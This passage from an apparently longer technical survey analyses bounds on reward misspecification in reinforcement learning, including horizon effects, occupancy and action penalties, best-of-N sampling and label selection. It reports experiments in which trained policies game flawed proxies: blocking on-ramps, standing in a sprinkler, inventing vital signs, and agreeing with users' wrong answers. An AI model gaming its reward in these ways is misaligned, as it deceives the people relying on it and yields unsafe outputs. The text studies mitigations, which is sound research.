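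A long horizon doesn't always produce such ratios, though. Suppose the agent's state depends only on its last action, and the training policy goes left or right with equal probability. A path of 100 steps to the right is 2^100 times as likely under a policy that always goes right as in training. But the training policy spends half its time in the right-hand state, so the density ratio there is only about 2. The corridor is different because a single left turn makes M unreachable.

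This distinction has changed how researchers estimate a policy's return from another policy's data. Traditional importance sampling weights whole trajectories by the ratio of their probabilities, and its variance can grow without limit as trajectories get longer. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) instead weight individual states by the ratio of their visitation frequencies. In *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found that weighting states does not always reduce the variance when the horizon is finite. They also give conditions under which the variance grows exponentially with the horizon when trajectories are weighted, but only polynomially when states are.

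Coverage conditions that compare the data with each step's distribution separately can add their own horizon factor, as they did in the three-state process. *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers a long chain in which only one policy is possible and the training data are that policy's occupancy. The density ratio is therefore 1 everywhere, but the per-step coefficient is still at least 1/(1−γ).

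### Training with a shorter horizon

Designers can train with a smaller discount factor than the one they use to judge the result. This shortens the horizon over which errors accumulate, but it also changes the objective. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) bound how much the value of a fixed policy changes. If rewards are between 0 and 1, lengthening the horizon never lowers the policy's value, and raises it by at most the difference between the two effective horizons. For γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that difference is 100 − 10 = 90.

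With a correct reward and correct transitions, the regret from training with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 is also at most 90. The optimal policy for 0.99 has a value at most 90 lower when evaluated at 0.9. The trained policy does at least as well at 0.9, and evaluating it at 0.99 instead does not lower its value.

The corridor shows both effects of a shorter horizon. Let n be 5, and suppose first that the proxy is correct and M is worth 1. At γ = 0.9, going through the corridor returns 5.9 and going left returns 7.2, so the trained policy goes left. At γ = 0.99, the corridor returns 95.1 and going left returns 79.2, so when judged at γ = 0.99 that policy has a regret of 15.9, even though it was trained on a perfect reward. Now suppose M is worth 0 but the proxy still assigns it 1. The policy trained at γ = 0.9 goes left and has no regret, while the policy trained at γ = 0.99 goes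 through the corridor and has a regret of 79.2.

The protection depends on the flaw being far away. In the original process, M and G are the same distance from S, so the proxy's optimal policy goes right for every γ above 0.

For reward errors, the bounds give no general reason to shorten the horizon. Let H be the effective horizon in training, and let the horizon for judging the result be 100. Combining the change in horizon with the uniform bound gives a regret of at most

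(100 − H) + 2εH = 100 − (1−2ε)H

If ε is below 0.5, the bound falls as H grows, so the full horizon gives the best guarantee. If ε is above 0.5, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it gives no guarantee.

Transition errors can reverse this conclusion, because their cost grows with the square of the horizon. For a correct reward and a transition error of ε_T, the classical lemma gives

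(100 − H) + ε_T(H² − H)

With ε_T = 0.02, the bound is lowest at an effective horizon of about 25, where it is 87. At the full horizon it is 198, or 99.5 with the tight lemma. A guarantee of 87 out of 100 is weak, but the comparison shows why an intermediate horizon can be best.

Jiang and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for models estimated from data. They assume known rewards and n samples of the next state for every state-action pair. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most the difference between the two horizons plus

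(2/(1−γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / (2n) )

where γ is the training discount factor, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one choice of transition probabilities. They show that Π never shrinks as γ rises. At γ = 0 it contains a single policy if there are no ties, namely the one that takes the highest immediate reward. For γ close to 1, it usually contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, a large share of all deterministic ones. A short horizon thus limits the number of policies that planning can choose from, which reduces overfitting in the same way as a simpler model does in statistics.

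The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. With 10 states, 2 actions and 50 samples per state-action pair, the bound is above 160 at γ = 0.9, although the loss cannot exceed 100.

In experiments, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random processes with 10 states and 2 actions, estimated models from 5 to 50 short trajectories, and evaluated the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. The best training discount factor was on average well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. No single discount factor was best for every amount of data, but one chosen by cross-validation did nearly as well as the best fixed choice for each amount. They found the same pattern in a planning algorithm that simulates possible futures, where an intermediate search depth worked best and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

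These results concern sampling noise, which more data removes. A second theorem in the paper also covers rewards estimated from samples, but assumes the samples are correct on average. A proxy with a systematic flaw violates this assumption. Cross-validation on the same labels would not reveal the flaw, because the held-out labels for M would also be 1.

Random processes also favour short horizons, because most actions there have no lasting effect. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify properties that limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds. It uses the largest difference κ between the optimal values of two states at the training discount factor, and the largest L1 distance δ between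 the next-state distributions of two actions in the same state. For training at γ and judging at a longer γ′, the loss is at most

(δ/2) κ (γ′ − γ) / ( (1−γ′)(1 − γ′(1−δ/2)) )

If κ = 1 and δ = 1, the loss from moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 is at most 8.9 instead of 90. If actions don't affect the next state, δ is 0 and there is no loss even at γ = 0. This bound also comes from an overlap argument, which Lobel and Parr acknowledge as a predecessor of theirs.

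Lefebvre and Durand also use the fact that, in a finite process, the optimal policy stops changing once γ passes a threshold, which they call the Blackwell discount factor. In the corridor with M worth 1, this threshold is about 0.946, an effective horizon of 18 steps. Training at a higher γ therefore adds estimation error without improving the objective.

### The average-reward limit

Some tasks have no natural end or discount factor, and their designers care about the long-run average reward per step. This average is the limit of (1−γ) times the return as γ approaches 1. In the three-state process, the average-reward regret of π̂ is 0.8.

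If the reward error is at most ε everywhere, the per-step regret bound of 2ε still holds as γ approaches 1, without further assumptions. The longer proof through value functions gives a per-step bound of 2ε/(1−γ), which goes to infinity in the same limit. This divergence comes from the proof, since the reward error is the same in both cases.

For transition errors, some assumption is necessary. In Lobel and Parr's example, the agent can never leave a worthless state once it enters. However small ε_T is, the agent eventually enters that state under the model, and the error per step approaches 1 as the horizon grows.

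Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, study the limit for approximate policy iteration. This method repeatedly estimates the value function of the current policy, with an error of up to δ, and then chooses a new policy that is within η of the best one-step improvement. After many rounds, the classical bound on its loss for discounted rewards is

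(η + 2γδ) / (1−γ)²

Multiplying by 1−γ leaves one horizon factor, so the bound per step becomes infinite as γ approaches 1, even though the method often works well in practice. Murthy and colleagues note that the discounted bound is tight in general, so a better one requires a narrower class of processes. They assume that under every deterministic policy the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it has some chance of staying where it is. (A simple transformation of the process ensures the second condition.) There is then a number c > 0 such that every policy spends at least a share c of its long-run time in every state. The loss in average reward after many rounds is at most

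((1+c)η + 2δ) / c

For η = 0, δ = 0.001 and c = 0.01, this is 0.2 per step. The discounted bound is 0.198 per step at γ = 0.99 but 20 per step at γ = 0.9999.

The new bound goes to zero with the errors, unlike the discounted one in the limit. But c can't exceed one divided by the number of states. With 10,000 states, the same δ gives a bound of at least 20, even though rewards between 0 and 1 allow a loss of at most 1. The condition also excludes the three-state process, where the agent never leaves G or M. Murthy and colleagues suggest making the agent act at random with a small probability, which reduces reward slightly, but this works only if some action leads out of each state.

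Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, similarly replace the horizon in Achiam's drift bound. They bound the share of long-run time that moves to different states by (K − 1) times the average difference between the two policies' actions. K is the largest value of Kemeny's constant over all policies. Kemeny's constant is the average number of steps the agent needs to reach a state drawn at random from its policy's long-run distribution.

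For example, suppose the agent returns from M to G with probability 0.1 per step, and a policy change raises its probability of leaving G from 0.01 to 0.02. The long-run share of time in M rises from 9.1% to 16.7%, a shift of 7.6 points. K is at most 11, so the bound allows 9.1 points. The limit on the drift depends on how quickly the agent recovers from a mistake, and no longer on the discount factor.

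Zhang and Ross also tested an algorithm that optimizes the average reward directly. It clearly outperformed its discounted counterpart on the hardest of their simulated robot tasks. Unlike the agents in the experiments on short horizons, Zhang and Ross's agents could keep collecting new data in simulation, so they had less to gain from a shorter horizon.

If data are limited, designers can use the data to choose the horizon. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, compute a policy and a lower bound on its average reward for each of several discount factors, then keep the policy with the highest lower bound. The number of samples needed depends on how much more total reward the agent can gain from a better starting state, but designers don't need to know that quantity in advance. The method assumes that the reward is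 known. With a proxy that is wrong by at most ε everywhere, the lower bound would remain valid after subtracting ε, whichever horizon the method chose.

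## Reducing the bound by restricting the policy or choosing the labels

The coverage bounds multiply a training error by a coefficient that grows as the optimized policy moves away from the training data. Designers can reduce this product by keeping the policy close to the base policy, which limits the coefficient, or by collecting labels where optimization is likely to take the policy, which reduces the error there.

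### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues study the first remedy for proxies that correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy π_0. Let ρ be the correlation, and let σ_r and σ_r̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy's occupancy. For any other policy π, define the standardized improvement

G_r(π) = (1−γ) × [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_0) ] / σ_r

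and define G_r̂(π) in the same way for the proxy. The factor 1−γ turns returns into averages per step. If π visits no state-action pair that the base policy never visits, then

G_r(π) ≥ (1/ρ) × [ G_r̂(π) − √( (1−ρ²) χ²(π) ) ]

where χ²(π) is the chi-squared divergence of π's occupancy from the base policy's.

To prove this, we subtract each reward's mean and divide by its standard deviation, both taken under the base policy. Call the results z for the true reward and ẑ for the proxy. Their means under d^π are G_r(π) and G_r̂(π). Under the base policy, ẑ − ρz has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ². The centred Cauchy–Schwarz step from the coverage bounds then shows that its mean under d^π, which is G_r̂(π) − ρG_r(π), is at most √((1−ρ²)χ²(π)). Solving for G_r(π) gives the theorem.

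In the three-state process, the training policy serves as the base policy and the correlation is 0.51. A policy that goes right with probability 0.01 + x has a standardized proxy improvement of 2.41x. The rewards depend only on the state, so state occupancies are enough to compute the divergence, and its square root is 10x. For positive x, the theorem gives

G_r ≥ (2.41x − 8.58x) / 0.514 = −12.0x

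This is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain from going right more often. For the always-right policy, it allows the return to fall by up to 133, and the actual fall is 78.4. Going left more often lowers the proxy return, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain there either, even though always going left would raise the true return by 0.792.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective:

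J_r̂(π) − (λ/(1−γ)) × √χ²(π), with λ = σ_r̂ √(1−ρ²)

In the example, an extra probability x of going right adds 19.8x to the proxy return and 70.5x to the penalty. The best policy under this objective is therefore the base policy, with a regret of 0.792 instead of 79.2. The penalty prevents reward hacking here but does not improve on the base policy. It also depends on a correct value for ρ. If the designers believed that ρ was above 0.97, the penalty would be smaller than 19.8x and the policy would always go right.

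A reward fitted to labels from the base policy usually correlates positively with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if its mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. In the example, the mean squared error of 0.0099 is 79% of the variance, so the correlation is only guaranteed to be at least 0.21.

A worse proxy doesn't guarantee a larger gain, despite the factor 1/ρ. The certified gain can't exceed √χ²(π) times (1 − √(1−ρ²))/ρ, and this multiplier increases with ρ, from 0.28 at ρ = 0.51 to 0.63 at ρ = 0.9. The theorem also limits policy regret, but only relative to the base policy. The regret of π is at most the base policy's regret minus the certified gain.

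Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that a certified gain may be impossible even if optimizing the proxy would improve the true reward. One of their examples is a one-step task. With probability 2/3, the agent chooses between action a, with true reward 1 and proxy reward 1, and action b, with true reward −1 and proxy reward 0. Otherwise it has no choice, and the true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1. The base policy picks a and b equally often, which makes the correlation between the two rewards 0.5. Always taking a is optimal under both rewards and raises the average true reward by 0.67. Under the theorem, however, the guarantee for that policy is only that it loses no more than 0.49, and no other policy has a guaranteed gain. They also prove that for every positive correlation there is some task in which maximizing the bound leads to the truly optimal policy. Whether a certified gain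 is possible therefore depends on the task, and they rely on experiments to show that it often is.

### The worst reward with the same correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy and look for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Their analysis leads to a sharper bound:

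G_r(π) ≥ ρ G_r̂(π) − √(1−ρ²) × √( χ²(π) − G_r̂(π)² )

We can write the true reward in terms of the proxy as z = ρẑ + √(1−ρ²)u, where u has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with ẑ under the base policy. The first term contributes ρG_r̂(π) to the mean of z under d^π. The mean of u under d^π depends only on the part of the density ratio that is uncorrelated with the proxy. That part has root mean square √(χ²(π) − G_r̂(π)²), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the mean of u is at least the negative of this value.

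In the three-state process, the sharper bound for a policy that goes right more often is −7.09x, which equals the change in true return. They are equal because, with three states, only two standardized rewards have the required correlation with the proxy, and the true reward is the worse of the two.

The sharper bound is never below the original one, and both are positive exactly when G_r̂(π) exceeds √((1−ρ²)χ²(π)). So it can guarantee a larger gain, but only where the original theorem already guarantees one. In the one-step task above, it reduces the permitted loss from 0.49 to 0.33.

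### Penalties on occupancies and on actions

Training with human feedback usually penalizes differences in action probabilities instead, comparing the policy with the base policy at each state the policy visits. This penalty is easy to compute, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it can't support a similar guarantee, because small changes in action probabilities can greatly change the occupancy measure.

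The proof covers all f-divergences, a family of measures that includes chi-squared and KL divergence, and any increasing function of the penalty. It uses a decision process in which an agent in state A earns a true reward of 1 and can move permanently to state B, where it earns −1. The proxy reward is −1 in A and 1 in B. The two rewards agree in two other states, where the agent's actions have no effect, and this agreement makes their overall correlation positive. The base policy leaves A with probability 1−γ per step, and a second policy leaves with twice that probability.

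At γ = 0.99, the second policy leaves A with probability 2% instead of 1%, so a third of the time the first policy spends in A is spent in B instead. With a correlation of 0.5, the true return falls by 8.3. The KL divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the second policy's states, is 0.0003. The KL divergence between their state occupancies is 0.014, about 43 times as large. As γ approaches 1, the action penalty vanishes but the loss per step does not, so for any fixed penalty strength, there is a process of this kind in which the penalty fails to prevent the loss.

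The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt. The policy doesn't influence the prompts, so the ratio of occupancies equals the ratio of response probabilities. For KL divergence, the penalties are also the same when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ once training covers multi-turn conversations or tool use.

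### Chi-squared and KL divergence

Both divergences are averages over the optimized policy's states and actions. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, and chi-squared divergence averages the ratio minus one. At M, where the always-right policy has a ratio of 100, these are 4.6 and 99. At the end of the five-step corridor, where the ratio is 100,000, they are 11.5 and 99,999. A KL penalty therefore increases slowly as a policy moves into regions that the training data hardly cover.

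The square root in the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues also matters, because it keeps the policy from moving at all unless the proxy gain is large enough. Suppose the designers of the three-state process instead subtract 1/β times the KL divergence between the action probabilities at S. The best policy then multiplies the base policy's odds of going right by e^{19.8β}. At β = 0.1 it goes right 6.8% of the time, for a regret of 5.4, and at β = 0.5 it does so 99.5% of the time, for a regret of 78.8. It goes right more often than the base policy for every positive β, because KL divergence is almost flat near the base policy and a small change adds almost no penalty. Plain chi-squared divergence is also almost flat there, but its square root grows in proportion to even a small change.

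### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments, each with a known flaw in the proxy.

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy rewards average speed and the true reward is based on commute times. Without a penalty, the policy learned to block highway on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the highway move faster.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions.
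- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin.
- For a chatbot, a large reward model stands in for the true reward and a smaller one serves as the proxy.
- In a gridworld, a robot should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered.

The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. The occupancy penalties shown cover states and actions together.

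| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action penalty, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action penalty, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy penalty, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
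| Occupancy penalty, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the base policy in every environment. The penalties differed most clearly in glucose control, where small changes to each dose can move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chi-squared action penalty gave a true reward of −74.8, slightly below the base policy's, while the occupancy penalty gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

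The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the chatbot experiment, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on state occupancies alone gave the best result, −10.24. Training on the true reward achieved −2.65, so preventing reward hacking recovered only a small part of the possible improvement.

Each result also uses the penalty strength that worked best. Liu and colleagues object that choosing this strength relied on the true reward, which designers don't know in practice. They chose the correlation parameter for their own method by its worst-case return. Their values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and they note that nobody has a principled way to set this parameter.

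Computing an occupancy penalty is harder than computing an action penalty, because the density ratio has no simple formula. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the base policy's. If this network is accurate, its output is the logarithm of the density ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the network received too little training in the original method, so policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. Training the network more thoroughly reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns.

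In the same five environments, optimizing against the worst correlated reward gave higher worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and its true returns were competitive. These worst-case figures leave out trajectories that enter states the base policy never visits, where the worst reward has no lower limit. A variant that restricts rewards to weighted sums of known features did best when the features were right, but its advantage shrank when the true reward used features missing from training.

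### Choosing the best of N responses

Designers can also restrict a policy without training it. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A small N keeps the resulting policy close to the base policy.

The three-state process shows why a larger N can be harmful. Suppose the designers draw N trajectories from the training policy and keep the one with the highest proxy return. They keep a trajectory that moves right whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. The regret is 0.792 for N = 1, 7.6 for N = 10 and 50.2 for N = 100.

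Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off for rewards of a single response. Take rewards between 0 and 1, let ε be the proxy's root mean square error under the base policy, and let C be the mean squared density ratio of a good comparison policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret relative to that policy is at most

C/N + √N × ε

The first term reflects the chance that none of the N responses is as good as one from the comparison policy. The second follows from a change of measure. Best-of-N sampling returns a given response only if it is among the N draws, so the response's probability is at most N times its probability under the base policy. Because this density ratio is at most N, the mean error under best-of-N sampling is at most √N times the root mean square error under the base policy.

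The bound is lowest when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), and its minimum is on the order of (Cε²)^(1/3). For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, that gives about 180 samples and a bound of around 0.14. A pessimistic method guarantees a regret on the order of √C × ε, which is 0.05 for the same values.

Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N sampling can grow in proportion to √N × ε even in problems where C is close to a constant. Even then, for every N there is a problem where the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). They also prove that for any method, however many responses it samples, and any C of at least 16 that the base policy allows, some combination of true reward, proxy and comparison policy gives a regret of at least √C × ε/4. The earlier pessimistic guarantee, 2√C × ε, is therefore within a factor of eight of the best possible.

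Best-of-N sampling can nearly match this limit under stronger coverage. If the comparison policy's largest density ratio is C_∞, then N only needs to exceed C_∞ by a logarithmic factor for the regret to be of order √C_∞ × ε, up to logarithmic factors. But C_∞ can be exponentially large even when C is small.

Their alternative maximizes the proxy reward minus a chi-squared penalty of (λ/2)(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the mean squared density ratio of policy π. To see why this works, note that the error in any policy's proxy reward is at most √C(π) × ε, which is at most (λ/2)C(π) + ε²/(2λ). The penalty covers the first part for the chosen policy. Comparing that policy with the comparison policy then gives a regret of at most

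√C × ε + (λ/2)C + ε²/(2λ)

With λ = ε/√C, this equals 2√C × ε. Huang and colleagues sample from the penalized policy by rejection, drawing responses from the base policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on its proxy reward. More sampling brings the output closer to the same penalized policy, so it can't cause unlimited overoptimization. The designers still have to choose λ without knowing C or ε.

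A KL penalty lacks this guarantee at any strength, and the resulting policy is much harder to simulate. At λ = 0.05, the chi-squared policy raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 21, whereas the KL policy can raise it by a factor of e^20, almost 500 million. Simulating the KL policy by rejection sampling then takes a similar number of draws.

KL divergence also grows slowly as best-of-N sampling moves away from the base policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) restates a bound of ln N − 1 + 1/N on this divergence. If the proxy gives no ties, increasing N from 10 to 1,000 raises the bound from 1.4 to 5.9 and the chi-squared divergence from 4.3 to 499. For rewards between 0 and 1, KL divergence limits the change in average reward to √(KL/2). For best-of-N sampling, this limit exceeds 1, the largest possible change, from N = 20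 onwards. Aminian and colleagues study a softer version that picks randomly among the N responses, favouring those with higher proxy rewards, and find that it reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

Huang and colleagues compared their pessimistic method with best-of-N sampling on mathematics and science questions, using 8,192 responses per question. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N sampling lowered the accuracy of the language model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest, best-of-N sampling raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, even though the pessimistic method used the best penalty strength for each task. Huang and colleagues suspect that the tasks favour best-of-N sampling because each answer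 is either right or wrong. A policy that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, therefore has the same density ratio for each of them, and C equals C_∞.

### Choosing where to collect labels

These methods all take the proxy's error as given. The second remedy, choosing the labels, reduces the error where optimization would exploit it. In the three-state process, designers who draw labels from the training policy need 302 labels for a 95% chance of at least one at M. If they first optimize a policy for the flawed proxy and draw labels from its occupancy, 99% of the labels are at M.

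*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for language models. The designers start with a cheap judge j, such as another language model. They choose a distribution ν, obtain true labels for n outputs drawn from it, and use the labels to correct the judge. They then train the base model π_0 on the corrected judge, which serves as the proxy r̂.

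The analysis assumes that training on a reward f produces the policy π_f(x), proportional to π_0(x)e^{βf(x)}. This policy maximizes the average of f minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base model, and a larger β means stronger optimization. Regret includes the penalty, too. It compares V_r(π_r) with V_r(π_r̂), where

V_r(π) = E_π[ r ] − KL(π‖π_0)/β

The reference point is thus the policy that the same training would produce from the true reward, and not the unpenalized optimum π*. The bound is

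V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_r̂) ≤ (β/2) × K × Var_ν(r̂ − r)

The coverage factor K is the largest density ratio, relative to ν, of any policy trained on a weighted average of r̂ and r.

To derive the bound, let F(f) be the highest penalized value that any policy achieves under reward f:

F(f) = (1/β) ln Σ_x π_0(x) e^{βf(x)}

The penalty is the same under both rewards, so V_r(π_r̂) equals F(r̂) plus the mean of r − r̂ under π_r̂. The regret is therefore

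F(r) − F(r̂) − E_{π_r̂}[ r − r̂ ]

Now move gradually from r̂ to r along r_t = (1−t)r̂ + tr. The derivative of F at the start is exactly the last mean, so the regret is what remains after a first-order approximation. The second derivative of F at t is β times the variance of r − r̂ under π_{r_t}. By Taylor's theorem, the regret is

β ∫₀¹ (1−t) Var_{π_{r_t}}(r − r̂) dt

Each variance is at most K times the variance under ν, and the weights 1−t integrate to 1/2, which gives the bound.

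The error is squared in the bound because π_r̂ maximizes the penalized value under r̂. A small error in the reward moves the policy slightly away from the best one, and a small move away from a maximum lowers the penalized value very little. Without the penalty, a small error can make the policy jump from one action to another, so regret can grow in proportion to the error.

The earlier example with two actions worth 0.6 and 0.4, and a proxy of 0.5 for both, shows when this helps. Suppose there is one step and the base policy chooses each action with equal probability. The penalized regret is 0.005 at β = 1 and 0.093 at β = 100. If the true rewards were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, both errors would be half as large. The regret would then fall to a quarter of its value at β = 1, but only to about half, or 0.043, at β = 100. Regret is proportional to the squared error only when β times the error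 is small.

### The envelope distribution

K depends on the unknown true reward, so Dandapanthula and colleagues take the worst case over a set of plausible rewards. For each output, they find the highest probability that training on any reward in the set could give it. Dividing these maxima by their sum gives the envelope distribution. No other choice of ν has a smaller worst-case coverage factor. If the worst-case factor is K, then K times ν(x) must be at least as large as the maximum for every x. Summing over all outputs shows that K is at least the sum of the maxima, and the envelope distribution attains this value.

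The set contains all rewards whose difference from the judge has a small variance and range. For this set, the envelope depends only on π_j, the model trained on the uncorrected judge. It favours outputs that π_j produces, with some extra weight on the rarer ones. Designers can sample from it by generating outputs with π_j and rejecting some of them.

The guarantee requires both the true reward and the corrected judge to lie in this set. Dandapanthula and colleagues say that this assumption "typically cannot be verified". If the judge's error is much larger than the designers allowed for, optimization could lead to outputs that the envelope hardly covers.

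They illustrate the benefit with a simple model that has one good output and K bad ones (K is now a number of outputs). The judge overrates all the bad outputs, and the base model produces them with total probability ε. Labeling an output corrects the judge only on that output. With enough optimization pressure, about K ln K labels suffice under the envelope distribution, and no distribution needs fewer, up to constants. Sampling from the base model takes about 1/ε times as many labels.

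For K = 100 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that 1,535 envelope labels correct every bad output with 95% probability. After 7,143 labels from the base model, the trained model still produces bad outputs more than a tenth of the time, also with 95% probability. Both methods would need fewer labels if each label also corrected the judge for similar outputs.

One experiment closely follows this model. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer, so they could calculate the effect of training exactly. Training on the uncorrected judge raised the base model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the error rate was still above 33%, whereas 256 labels on answers drawn from the envelope reduced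 it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

In the other, more realistic experiment, a small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor visits, and the judge scored how complete they were. Scoring for completeness encouraged the model to invent vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for the physicians who would provide true labels, and another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes.

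| Labels used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| From the base model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| From the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The difference in quality between the two sources of labels is 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope labels thus prevented the damage from optimization but barely improved quality over the untrained model. The reference was a language model, so the experiment can't show whether physicians would agree.

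A simpler option is to label outputs of π_j directly. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that this is not enough when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output to different degrees. Strong optimization concentrates π_j on the most overrated kind, so the labeled outputs rarely include the others. Repeating the process after each correction would eventually reveal them, but would require more labels and training runs.

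### Labels for a pessimistic learner

The best states to label also depend on how the learner uses the proxy. Envelope sampling targets overestimates because ordinary optimization exploits them. A pessimistic learner needs accurate rewards only in the states that a good policy visits.

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, derive a rule for this case. The designers have a fixed dataset of transitions without rewards and can afford to label only a few. The learner fits a pessimistic reward model to those labels and uses it to fill in the missing rewards. Zhang and colleagues bound the regret by the sum of two terms. The first depends only on the transitions in the dataset, so labels can't change it. The second is

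(2α/(1−γ)) × √( E_{(s,a)∼d^{π*}}[ u(s,a)² ] )

where u measures how little the existing labels reveal about the reward of a pair, and α sets the width of the confidence interval.

Suppose the three-state process has no labels yet and each state has its own unknown reward. The average of u² under the optimal policy is then 1. With the standard amount of regularization, a label at G lowers this average by 0.495 and a label at S lowers it by 0.005. A label at M has no effect on it because the optimal policy never visits M, but that label would be the most valuable of the three for a designer who plans to optimize the flawed proxy directly.

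Nobody knows the optimal policy's path in advance, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it. After each label they retrain the policy, treat the states with the highest estimated values as temporary targets, and look for uncertain states from which the agent can reach them. They report that a small number of labels gives nearly the same performance as complete labels in a variety of domains. The bound assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The approximation can also be inaccurate at the start, when a poor reward model may assign high values to the wrong states.
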